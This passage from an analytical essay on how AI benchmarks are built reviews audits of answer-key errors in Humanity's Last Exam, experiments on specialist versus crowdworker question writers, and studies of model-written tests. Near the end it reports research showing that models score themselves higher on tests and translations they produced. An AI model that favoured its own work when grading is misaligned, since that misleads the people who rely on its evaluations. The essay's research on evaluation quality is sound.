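FutureHouse, a research organisation, is one of three groups that have estimated how many errors HLE contains. In 2025 it used human experts and its own AI literature-search system to review HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half and that the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. Ríos also blames the errors on the rule that models had to fail a question for it to be accepted.

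HLE's organisers replied with lower figures. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set. They based this on a sample of 200 questions, so chance alone could move it by about five points either way. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions like FutureHouse's, they found 18% disagreement.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how each group counted. The organisers used several reviewers and let each question's author respond. When they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, their figure rose to 25%. In some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter, which is a good reason not to treat every objection as an error.

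Their other two arguments are weaker. They say some answers come from the question author's own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily check against the literature. This may be true, but it leaves users of the benchmark relying on one person's word. They also say some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But HLE's instructions to reviewers required an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and a model gets no indication that a particular question follows a looser rule.

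The largest audit of HLE is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), by a team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The team checked all 2,500 questions, approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the other 73% were necessarily wrong, because some revisions changed only the question author's explanation, which isn't scored, and many of the uncertain questions were in subjects where the team couldn't settle the answer.

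We can estimate the share of faulty questions from the scores. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points on the whole text-only benchmark and by 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Its scores on the other questions should have stayed about the same, so the corrected questions must make up about 9.95/38.04 of the total, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

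The corrected questions also turned out to be fairly easy. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of them correctly, compared with 43% of the whole corrected benchmark, and all seven models in the results show a difference in the same direction. This is what we would expect if many of these questions had passed the filter because of their faults. (Some of the difference may come from uncorrected errors among the uncertain questions.)

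One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if both models are the same. HLE's answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips introduce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the algorithm. Under the old key, a model that reasoned correctly from the algorithm would be marked wrong, which would make the question look difficult.

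Zhai and colleagues used models to help find errors and suggest repairs, which could have biased some of the new answers towards what models tend to say. Human experts made the final decisions, but the higher scores are not fully independent evidence that the new answers are right. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the errors distorted comparisons between models less than they distorted claims about how far models fall short of experts.

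Between 15% and 30% of HLE's questions probably had a serious fault. The 21% in the worked example falls in that range by coincidence, because nobody knows how many of the original submissions had wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues have announced HLE-Rolling, an updated version that will include corrections and new questions.

### Specialists made these mistakes

Most of HLE's authors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, so expertise didn't prevent the errors. FrontierMath, which specialists also wrote, has had a similar problem. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the benchmark's first four tiers, according to a short item on the news aggregator Backlist (*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Scores rose after the corrections, and the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

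Designers could not have used general authors instead, because the filter makes an author's accuracy more important. If 20% of the submissions in the worked example had wrong keys, and models still missed 20% of the sound ones, questions with wrong keys would make up 56% of those that passed.

Because of the filter, a typical HLE question is weak evidence about its author's usual work. A chemist who gets 19 answer keys out of 20 right is reliable by most standards, but the question with the wrong key is the one every model is most likely to fail. The fault in the speculative decoding question may even come from expertise, since only someone who had worked with the hardware would be likely to think of rounding differences.

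Specialists also wrote GPQA's questions, and reviewers rejected only 3.5% of the Diamond questions. The difference from HLE may be partly because GPQA's questions are easier, which makes their answers easier to check, and because the reviewers worked differently. But GPQA also had other specialists answer every question, and used their answers to decide how much the question's writer earned and which questions entered Diamond. A designer who has only a few hours of specialist time per question should probably use some of it to have a second person solve the question.

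### Deleting information until the model fails

An author can also make a task artificially hard even when its recorded answer is correct. Bercovich says many authors start with instructions that work and remove words until the model fails. Some build a task with an AI system and delete part of the solution, with no evidence that anyone could reconstruct the missing part from what remains.

Suppose a task asks an agent to add late fees to a company's unpaid invoices. The instructions say that the company charges 2% a month once an invoice is 45 days old, and the agent succeeds. The author then deletes the 45-day figure to make the task harder. Every agent now assumes the more usual 30 days and fails. The arithmetic is the same, but the agent also has to guess a number.

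Bercovich checks by putting the missing fact back and running the agents again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, all of its difficulty came from leaving that fact out. He is also suspicious when several agents give the same wrong answer, as they do here, because they have often made a reasonable assumption that the author didn't share.

The check needs some judgement, because finding a fact can be part of the job. If the 45 days appear in a contract among the task's files, a good bookkeeper would look there. The shorter instructions are then fair, even though restoring the fact would make this version much easier too. Similarly, an agent that has to find out why a server keeps crashing has little left to do once told the cause. The author therefore has to show both that the information matters and that an agent could have found it.

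Authors can also make a task harder without testing anything useful, by halving the time limit, demanding a complicated output format or raising a numerical threshold that agents only just reach. HLE's reviewers had instructions to mark down questions that were hard only because they involved large calculations, since the models had no calculator.

Poor formatting can have the same effect. HLE's review guide notes that models often get a question right after someone improves its mathematical notation, so a badly typeset question had a better chance of passing the filter than a clear one. Zhai and colleagues classified the faults in the wording of HLE's computer science questions and found that 94.6% were notation or formatting errors.

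Bercovich also wants authors to state what makes a task hard and compare this with the agents' logs. If the invoice task's author says the hard part is handling partial payments, but every agent fails because it charged fees after 30 days, the task is hard for the wrong reason. The author then has to change the instructions, the files or the claim about what the task tests.

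## Experiments comparing specialist and general authors

Specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam and got many of the answers wrong, but we can't infer from that how general authors would have done under the same rules. A direct test would give both groups the same assignment and compare the results. The closest experiments come from language research and medical education. In 2021, two overlapping teams of researchers, mostly at New York University, tested whether expert help improves the questions that crowdworkers write. Medical schools have compared exam questions written by doctors with and without training in question writing.

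### Expert feedback for crowdworkers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Everyone read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it. The instructions asked for one clearly correct answer and for wrong options that would tempt somebody who had only skimmed the text. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four groups:

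- The baseline group got no further help.
- The justification group also wrote a short explanation of each question, including what made it hard.
- The expert group took a tutorial on what makes a question clear, difficult and creative, and the best 60% went on to three practice rounds. After each round, three researchers graded at least four questions per worker, sent feedback and dropped the lowest fifth of the workers.
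- The crowd group had the same tutorial and practice rounds. Researchers graded the first round, and then the best workers took over the grading.

Each group produced about 1,500 questions, excluding practice rounds. Ten other crowdworkers answered each question in a random sample of 500 from each group. Nangia and colleagues also gave the questions to RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, two strong language models of the time. Their main measure was the human–model gap, which is human accuracy minus model accuracy. They trusted it most on the unanimous questions, where everyone whose vote helped determine the correct answer had agreed.

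| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa gap, unanimous questions | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| UnifiedQA gap, unanimous questions | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| RoBERTa gap, whole subset | 8.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| UnifiedQA gap, whole subset | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Human accuracy, whole subset | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |

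On the unanimous questions, the gap for both models was about twice as large in the expert group as in the baseline group. Crowd feedback widened it much less, and asking for explanations did not help. About half of the 100 explanations the researchers read were copies or near-copies of others, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question".

The expert method costs $4.23 per question if the researchers' time is counted at a PhD student's rate. Crowd grading cost more than expert grading because the project also had to pay the graders. Most of the extra cost is for training, which a designer pays for only once. After that, new questions cost $1.75 each, the same as in the baseline group. If the trained workers had gone on to write 5,000 questions, the average cost would have fallen to about $2.53 per question, including the researchers' time.

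### Harder, or just less clear?

The result looks weaker on the whole subset, where the gap between people and UnifiedQA didn't grow. UnifiedQA scored 2.7 points lower on the expert group's questions than on the baseline group's, while people scored 3.1 points lower. RoBERTa scored 6.6 points lower, so its gap with people did grow.

People may have made more mistakes because the questions needed closer reading, or because some had two defensible answers. A worker under pressure to write subtle wrong options will sometimes write one that is arguably right. Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that the low-agreement questions may be more ambiguous, so they concentrate on those with high agreement.

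Keeping only the unanimous questions is a sensible way to remove ambiguity, but it discards a lot of work. Of the 500 questions sampled from each group, 340 were unanimous in the baseline group and 271 in the expert group. A designer who kept only these would pay about $2.57 per baseline question and $7.80 per expert question, before paying anyone to check them. The expert method would then cost three times as much per question as the baseline, up from a little over twice as much.

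The subsets are also small. UnifiedQA got about 20 of the 271 expert questions wrong and about 13 of the 340 baseline questions. At the baseline error rate, it would have missed about 10 of the 271, so its wider gap comes from roughly ten extra mistakes by a single model. RoBERTa's result is more reliable because, averaged over six training runs, it made about 40 mistakes on the expert questions, compared with 21 expected at the baseline rate.

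The advantage of expert over crowd feedback depends even more on the unanimous questions. Across all the questions, the two groups' work was almost equally hard for both models. UnifiedQA, for example, scored 88.1% on the crowd group's questions and 87.7% on the expert group's. Nangia and colleagues have some other evidence for preferring experts. The expert graders agreed with one another much more than the crowd graders did (0.65 against 0.33, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). The crowd group's questions also became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, after the only round that experts graded, but this timing isn't strong evidence because workers might learn most from their first feedback whoever gives it.

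#### What the experts contributed

The experts in this experiment graded, taught and selected general authors but wrote no questions themselves. The design can't separate the effect of the teaching from that of the selection. Only about a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round, whereas the baseline group had no similar selection. Keeping the best fifth of the baseline workers might have produced much of the same improvement without any feedback.

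The experts were researchers in language understanding who knew how to write good test questions for models, but they, too, were not specialists in the subjects of the passages. Nangia and colleagues chose passages that people without special knowledge could follow, such as travel writing, letters and fiction. Any literate author could work out the right answer, so we can't draw conclusions from the experiment about fields like organic chemistry, where a general author might not be able to.

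The expert group's questions were harder to answer from the passage and options alone, an improvement that doesn't depend on anyone's view of ambiguity. A version of RoBERTa that saw the passage and the four options but not the question picked the right answer 69.9% of the time for the baseline questions, which is possible when only one option matches anything in the passage. For the expert group's questions, the figure was 52.0%, still about twice what guessing would achieve.

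Other measures didn't improve. The researchers used the results of 90 model versions to estimate how difficult each question was and how well it distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. The expert group's questions were the hardest of the four groups, but all four groups' questions distinguished between models about equally well. The expert group also wrote more questions that would fit any passage, such as "Which of the following is true?" These made up 15% of a sample of its questions, compared with 3% for the baseline group.

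Two older sets of crowdsourced questions, CosmosQA and QuAIL, were considerably harder for models than any set in this experiment. Their designers had told workers what type of question to write, for example one about the order of events. The passages also came from different sources, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference, but specifying the type of question might raise difficulty more than a round of expert feedback would.

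### Linguists who revised the instructions

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), Parrish, Huang and colleagues had experts look for weaknesses in the natural language understanding (NLU) data while crowdworkers were still writing it, and change the crowdworkers' instructions every week.

The task was natural language inference, which had produced many accidental clues in SNLI, and workers again wrote one statement for each of the three labels. The researchers divided 121 workers into three groups of similar initial skill, and 99 of them took part. Over five weekly rounds, each group wrote about 17,500 examples. In each round, other workers checked 500 examples per group, and the researchers used only the checked examples for testing.

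The baseline group kept the same instructions throughout. For the second group, five linguists with graduate training in syntax and semantics studied each week's examples. They banned words that gave away the label, such as "never" in incorrect statements. They also offered bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges. After the first round, for example, they noticed that most statements relied only on information in the original sentence, so they began paying workers to use background knowledge as well. The third group worked the same way but could also talk to the linguists in a chat channel.

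The linguists' two groups wrote harder examples than the baseline group. After five rounds, a RoBERTa model that had learned the task from older data scored 87% on the baseline group's checked examples, 82% on the second group's and 84% on the chat group's. Parrish and colleagues give the scores for every round in an earlier version of the paper. After the first round, before the linguists had changed any instructions, the scores were 84%, 82% and 86%, so two of the five points between the baseline and the second group were there from the start. Allowing for these starting scores, the linguists made the second group's examples about three points harder relative to the baseline, and the chat group's about five points harder. Each starting score comes from only 500 examples, so some of the differences between them are probably chance.

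The same early version says that the linguists' data was harder "without loss of quality", a phrase missing from the published abstract. The published figures show a small loss on some measures. Checkers confirmed 93.7% of the labels in the baseline group, 89.8% in the second group and 91.4% in the chat group, and agreement between checkers fell from 0.71 to 0.66 and 0.64. Parrish and colleagues suggest this is because challenging examples are harder to check. When they read examples from the three groups, they found them equally free of typing errors and wrong labels. Their explanation may well be right, but as with the reading questions, lower agreement could also mean that some examples were less clear.

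The linguists reduced the clues that let a model guess the label without reading the original sentence. The difference from the baseline group widened over the five rounds, although it barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). In all three groups' data, a model could still guess the label better than chance.

Training on the linguists' examples didn't improve models' performance on two outside datasets. It did help on some examples designed to catch models that rely on words the two sentences share, but only after the linguists had set challenges about shared words, and the effect was statistically significant for only one of the two models tested. This suggests that the linguists fixed the specific weaknesses they looked for without improving the data in general. The reduction in clues matters more than the training result for someone building a benchmark, because benchmarks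 are used to test models.

The chat channel had no measurable effect on the data. Only about half of the group used it, even though the researchers paid people to take part. The chat took the linguists 8 to 10 hours a week, on top of the 10 to 12 they already spent studying the examples. The baseline group's examples cost 38 cents each. With the linguists' time valued at $40 an hour, their revisions added 31% to that cost, and revisions with chat added 59%.

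This experiment comes closer to testing field knowledge, since linguists study how the meaning of one sentence follows from another. But the linguists chose the banned words with the same statistic that Gururangan and colleagues had used on SNLI, which a programmer with no training in linguistics could have computed. Measuring what the linguists' training added would have required another group, whose data was reviewed every week by someone without that training. Workers in the linguists' groups could also earn more than those in the baseline group by attempting the challenges, though they attempted only about a quarter of them.

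### Training doctors to write exam questions

Everyone who writes medical school exams knows some medicine, so researchers can compare authors who differ in their training as question writers but have similar knowledge of the field.

*Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments* (Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu, 2019) reviewed 13 studies on writing medical school exam questions. In one of the best known, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2002) published quality ratings for 555 questions from three American medical schools. Overall quality was low, but questions by writers who had trained with the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which publishes the standard guide to writing such questions, were rated significantly higher than questions by writers with no formal training.

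The raters had trained with the NBME too, so they might have favoured questions in the style they had learned, as Jozefowicz and colleagues admitted. Karthikeyan and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because they define a good question as one that follows the accepted guidelines. On that definition, though, the study mostly shows that people who learn a set of rules follow them more often, not that questions which follow the rules measure medical knowledge any better.

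#### Training against experience

In *Does Educator Training or Experience Affect the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions?*, Webb, Phuong and Naeger (2015) compared questions by writers with different levels of training and seniority. They took 200 unedited questions from a radiology department's files, 50 each by faculty trained in question writing, other faculty, residents (qualified doctors training as radiologists) and medical students. Two readers who didn't know who had written each question checked it for 11 flaws, and they disagreed on only 17 of 2,200 judgements.

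| Authors | Questions with at least one flaw | Flaws per question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained faculty | 34% | 0.4 |
| Other faculty | 76% | 1.5 |
| Residents | 74% | 1.5 |
| Students | 88% | 1.7 |

The training was brief. One trained author had attended a two-hour workshop, another a one-hour online session, and the third had received two hours of individual coaching. All three had also read published guides. Among the untrained authors, the most common flaw was an unfocused question, such as "Nuclear medicine tests are...", which a student can't begin to answer without reading the options. It occurred 57 times in their 150 questions and never in the trained authors' 50.

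Untrained faculty did no better than residents or students, apart from a few differences that weren't statistically significant. If most of these flaws come from not knowing the rules of question writing, we wouldn't expect years of practising radiology to fix them. This is the best evidence in this section that knowing a field and building a good test are separate skills, a view Bercovich holds about agent tasks.

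The study included only three trained authors, and they weren't typical. All three had senior teaching roles, and one ran the course that the questions were for. People who care enough about exams to take such jobs might have written better questions without any training. Webb and colleagues also took their list of flaws partly from the guides that the trained authors had read, so the study has some of the same circularity as the one by Jozefowicz and colleagues.

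Training didn't remove every flaw. The trained authors made one option much longer than another about as often as their untrained colleagues. In ten of their questions, a student could have picked the right answer because it had the most in common with the other options, compared with six or seven questions for each of the other groups. This flaw tends to appear when an author writes the wrong options by changing one detail of the right answer at a time.

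Ten of the 11 flaws on the checklist concern form. The other is failing to test anything important, which takes knowledge of the field to judge. On this item the trained faculty had no failures, the other faculty had 4, the residents 7 and the students 11. These numbers are too small to prove that seniority helps, but they run in the expected direction. A checklist almost entirely about form was unlikely to detect much benefit from knowing more radiology. It also didn't check whether the recorded answer was correct, which is where a specialist's knowledge should matter most.

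#### Do better-written questions work better?

Teaching people to follow the rules for writing questions is fairly easy. Scott, King and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of an Intervention to Improve Quality of Single-best Answer Multiple-choice Questions*, showed eight residents and students a half-hour lecture, and the average score of their questions rose from 3.79 to 5.42 out of 6. The study had no control group, and the researchers had based their scoring checklist on the lecture.

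A harder test is whether students' answers to the new questions are more informative. Abdulghani, Irshad and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of longitudinal faculty development programs on MCQs items writing skills*, analysed 2,207 questions from three years of exams at a medical college in Riyadh that ran one-day workshops twice a year. The share of questions with writing flaws fell from 8.5% to 3.0%, and the questions became harder, with average scores falling from 80% to 74%. But mean discrimination, which measures how well a question separates strong students from weak ones, barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.37. The share of questions that discriminated poorly did fall, from 12.2% to 8.4%, so the workshops may have helped question writers avoid their worst questions.

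Abdulghani and colleagues had no comparison group, and other changes at the college over those years could explain the results. *The Impact of Item Writer Training on Item Statistics of Multiple-Choice Items* (Iramaneerat, 2012) had a better design. It compared teachers who attended three short workshops with teachers who didn't, both before and after the workshops. The two groups' questions discriminated about equally well beforehand, and the participants' questions discriminated better afterwards. Karthikeyan and colleagues call this improvement statistically significant in one part of their review and non-significant in another, so it is unclear how sure we can be of it. The participants had also volunteered, so they may have been keener to improve than their colleagues.

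Reviewing questions may improve them as much as training their authors does. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a Saudi medical school where questions in medicine, paediatrics and surgery exams better distinguished stronger students from weaker ones after a committee began reviewing them. Review might also explain why students' questions can perform as well as their teachers'.

Williams, Kaiser and Long (2026), in *Comparison of Psychometric Performance of Faculty and Student Authored Anatomy Exam Items*, compared 189 questions by anatomy faculty with 62 by fourth-year medical students on eight exams for first-year students. The student authors had a guide to question writing and a weekly two-hour workshop, and faculty reviewed every question before use. The two groups' questions were equally difficult on average. Of 24 comparisons of difficulty and discrimination, three showed a significant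 difference, two favouring the students and one the faculty. Both results favouring the students come from the same exam. Two tables give identical averages for different statistics on that exam, so at least one of these results may be a copying error.

Each exam had between 5 and 12 student questions, so Williams and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference. They also point out that their results partly reflect the faculty's editing. The students' original questions may have been much worse than their teachers' questions, but nobody recorded how many needed major changes.

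*Inclusion of MCQs written by radiology residents in their annual evaluation* compared residents' questions with their teachers'. The residents' questions separated strong candidates from weak ones better, with a mean discrimination of 0.34 against 0.23. But they were also easier (81% correct answers against 64%) and had more wrong options that hardly anyone chose. Teachers may set questions so obscure that a resident's knowledge makes little difference, although the figures alone can't confirm that.

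Even the least experienced authors in these studies had spent years in medical school, and the students in the anatomy study had already passed the course, so the results don't suggest that a crowdworker could write an anatomy exam. Authors may need to know enough to get the answer right and see what matters, with further knowledge helping less than writing practice and good review. The knowledge needed is much greater for a benchmark like GPQA, whose questions are difficult even for people with doctorates in the field.

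### What the studies varied and measured

| Study | Who wrote the questions | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nangia and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Feedback and selection, by experts or by other workers | Difficulty for models, human agreement, clues, discrimination |
| Parrish and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Linguists' revisions to the instructions, and a chat channel | Difficulty for models, human agreement, clues, value as training data |
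| Jozefowicz and colleagues | Medical school authors | Training in question writing | Quality ratings |
| Webb and colleagues | Radiology faculty, residents and students | Training in question writing, and seniority | Writing flaws |
| Iramaneerat | Clinical teachers | Training in question writing | Difficulty, discrimination |
| Abdulghani and colleagues | Medical faculty | Years of repeated workshops | Writing flaws, difficulty, discrimination |
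| Williams and colleagues | Anatomy faculty and students | Seniority, with faculty review for all | Difficulty, discrimination |

No study in the table compares specialists with authors from outside the field. In the AI experiments, general authors wrote everything, and the kind of expert supporting them varied. In the medical studies, every author had at least some medical education.

The last column has a similar gap, because none of the outcomes compares scores with performance outside the test. Nearly all of them concern how hard the questions are or how well written they look. The tests for clues come closest to measuring validity, because a model that can answer without reading the question earns points for something other than comprehension.

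Discrimination does not reliably fill that gap, because testers usually calculate it by comparing success on one question with the total score on the same exam. Suppose a radiology exam has 99 questions about the names of diseases and one that asks the student to find a fracture on an X-ray. Students who memorise names will get high totals, and some of them will miss the fracture. The X-ray question may then have the worst discrimination on the exam, and an examiner who relied on that statistic would remove it, although it is the only question that resembles a radiologist's work.

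The AI results are also old. RoBERTa and UnifiedQA are far weaker than current models, which would probably get nearly all of the questions in both experiments right, leaving little or no gap to compare. Learning to write questions that RoBERTa gets wrong may teach an author nothing about what is difficult for a model released in 2026. The results about people, including that expert graders agree with one another more than crowdworkers do, should be more likely to still hold.

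Benchmark tasks can also take much longer to write now. Nangia and colleagues estimated that a worker needed 12 to 15 minutes to read a passage and write two questions, whereas a Terminal-Bench task can take its author and reviewer more than forty hours. In that time, a general author could learn a fair amount about the field, and a specialist could learn how to build a verifier. Differences that show up in a seven-minute question might therefore shrink, but they might also grow, because a long task gives an author who doesn't know the work many more chances to make mistakes.

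A more informative experiment would vary field knowledge and training in task writing separately. For a bookkeeping benchmark, a designer could recruit accountants and general authors, teach half of each group to write and test agent tasks, and give all four groups the same number of paid hours. Other accountants would check the answers without knowing who wrote each task, and mark any task that no bookkeeper would do. The designer would then run a dozen models on each group's tasks and on a real company's accounts for a month, and see which group's scores best predicted performance on the accounts.

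## Tasks written by language models

A designer can have a language model write the tasks instead of paying people to write them. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of benchmarks used model-generated items. The review covered papers up to 2024, so the share is probably higher now.

### From specification to benchmark

A benchmark designer gives a model a specification, usually with some example tasks, and asks for more tasks than the benchmark needs. Programs or other models filter out the bad ones, and people check the remaining tasks or a sample of them.

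Zheng, Luo and colleagues (*BenchBench*, 2026) tested on a large scale how well models carry out this procedure. They summarised the topics and vocabulary of four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. At least six models then wrote questions from each summary, with quotas for topic, format and difficulty. After automatic checks for ambiguity, wrong answers and broken rules, 14,893 of the 16,669 questions (89%) remained. Two people also read a sample, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 questions. That rate is low, but their ratings of ambiguity agreed less than chance would predict.

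For agent tasks, another agent can act as the filter by checking whether each task is solvable. *WebForge* (2026) kept 934 of 1,260 generated web-browsing tasks this way. *GTA* (2026), another set of web tasks, had people check 100 tasks at random, and they agreed with 87% of the answers. Checking a sample estimates the error rate but leaves any errors outside the sample in the benchmark.

### The same brief for people and a model

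In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests written by crowdworkers. CondaQA tests reasoning about what a negation implies. For example, a passage says that a fire destroyed nearly everything Parsons owned except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a text.

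The model did badly with the crowdworkers' instructions, so the researchers wrote new prompts. They had it write eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters. One researcher judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, meaning they followed the original guidelines.

Sixteen language researchers compared human-written and model-written questions. They judged the model's questions valid slightly more often, at 64.5% versus 58.1% on CondaQA and 81.2% versus 78.1% on DROP. With about 30 pairs from each test, the gap is only two questions on CondaQA and one on DROP, so the model and the human writers produced valid questions at roughly the same rate.

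The results for difficulty were different. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CondaQA and a score out of 100 on DROP, which gives partial credit.

| Model tested | CondaQA, by people | CondaQA, by model | DROP, by people | DROP, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
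| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions, but the DROP gap probably overstates the effect of authorship. The human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard, as o3-mini scored higher (84.3) on the larger set they came from. DROP's crowdworkers also had to write questions that an older model couldn't answer, a requirement GPT-4 Turbo didn't have. And the researchers dropped model-written questions if fewer than two of three people agreed on the answer, which may have removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones.

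GPT-4o came last on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the model-written ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that model-written tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. But judging by the percentages, there were only about 60 model-written questions, and first and last place were only about five questions apart. On DROP, the order of the models didn't change. The CondaQA ranking may have changed only because a small, easy test separates models poorly.

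Newer models appear to write better problems in *CHIMERA* (2026), where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote mathematics and physics problems. In a blind comparison, two other models both rated these problems higher on average than problems from Humanity's Last Exam for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam is a weak baseline, though, because its designers selected questions that models got wrong, and many faulty questions got in that way. OpenAI and Google also made both the models that wrote the problems and the models that judged them, and no people took part in the ranking.

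Evidence on model rankings is mixed too. Zheng and colleagues found that rankings were stable in some subjects whichever model wrote the questions, but not in others. Basing questions on real documents may help. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compared models' scores on such questions with their scores on human-written ones. *SHELF* (2026), a model-written benchmark of bibliographic tasks, cites this work as evidence that the two kinds of test can rank models similarly.

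Expert approval is not enough to show that a test works. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 22 questions for a university course. Experts rated them about 4.5 stars out of 5, and the researchers concluded that the questions could match human-written ones, although they hadn't tested any for comparison. On five questions, all 45 students gave the same answer. Ten of the other 17 had negative discrimination, which would normally mean that stronger students got them wrong more often. The negative values may be partly due to the analysis, which put exam answers and students' star ratings on a single scale.

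### Keys and verifiers

A model that writes a task usually has to supply the answer as well, so the answer key may be wrong if the question is too hard for the model. Questions that the model can answer reliably don't test anything beyond its own ability.

Models struggle to write verifiers even when they understand the task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short programming problems and asked them either to judge whether a solution was correct or to write tests for it. The models judged solutions fairly well, but their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Many of the tests enforced requirements missing from the problem statement, which is also the main fault in SWE-bench Verified.

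Chen and colleagues found that the models wrote tests with useful inputs but were bad at working out the expected results. A test for a function that counts working days might sensibly use a week with a public holiday but give the expected result as five days instead of four, so every correct program would fail it.

One remedy is to throw away any test set that rejects a solution known to be correct. This cut the rate of false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the test sets remained. Running a correct solution and copying its results into the tests increased the number of usable sets by a factor of 3.3 to 10.6, and the repaired tests still caught about 94% of wrong solutions.

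Most of these experiments used fairly small models that had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced the gap between judging and writing for Claude Opus, but it didn't help GPT-5.1 write tests. The copying method also needs a correct solution, which somebody has to provide when the task is new.

### Tests that favour their writer

When a model writes a test's answer key, errors in the key lower its own score less than they lower other models' scores. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong while writing the key, then makes the same mistakes when it takes the test. It scores 100, while a better model that answers every question correctly scores 90.

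Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage for seven models. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, which corrects for the difficulty of the test, and calculated

bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-made test)

The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model at the group average on the human-made mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on the mathematics test it wrote.

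Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of wrong answer keys by keeping the human-written questions and replacing only the answers with the model's own. They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong keys, and the rest to the model's choice of subjects and its style. The bias fell almost to zero when several models wrote questions, rephrased one another's work and helped correct the keys. The average correlation between scores on the model-written tests and scores on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

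Style matters more in languages that models write poorly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translated them into English and judged the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. Claude ranked itself 0.55 of a place higher than the other two models ranked it, and the gap was 0.29 for GPT and 0.26 for Gemini. When a separate program scored the translations, these advantages shrank to 0.09 for Claude, 0.24 for GPT and 0.12 for Gemini. Much of the bias therefore came from models judging their own work.

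The test texts still gave the models that wrote them some advantage. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts contained long runs of repeated phrases, and models translated their own repetitive text better than other models did. Xu and colleagues report that bias nearly disappears in languages such as English, but in their test of chat answers, GPT-4.1's bias was nearly as large in English (0.205) as in Bemba (0.218).

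Zheng and colleagues found that GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on computer science questions written by their own family than on those written by other families, while Claude models scored 9.1 points lower. These figures aren't corrected for difficulty, and Claude may have written harder questions, so the result doesn't contradict the other studies.

### Drifting towards easy tasks

In the same English computer science tests, the tested models averaged between 85% and 91% correct, depending on which model wrote the questions. The quotas required questions ranging from simple recall to very hard reasoning.

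Strong models may fail to identify what makes a question hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well models could predict the measured difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All of them struggled to identify the hard ones, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tested how well five recent agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, could write training tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks fell outside the required range of difficulty for that model. Every agent had an overall score below 0.20 out of 1. Training tasks serve a different purpose from benchmark tasks, but a benchmark designer also has to aim at a level of difficulty.

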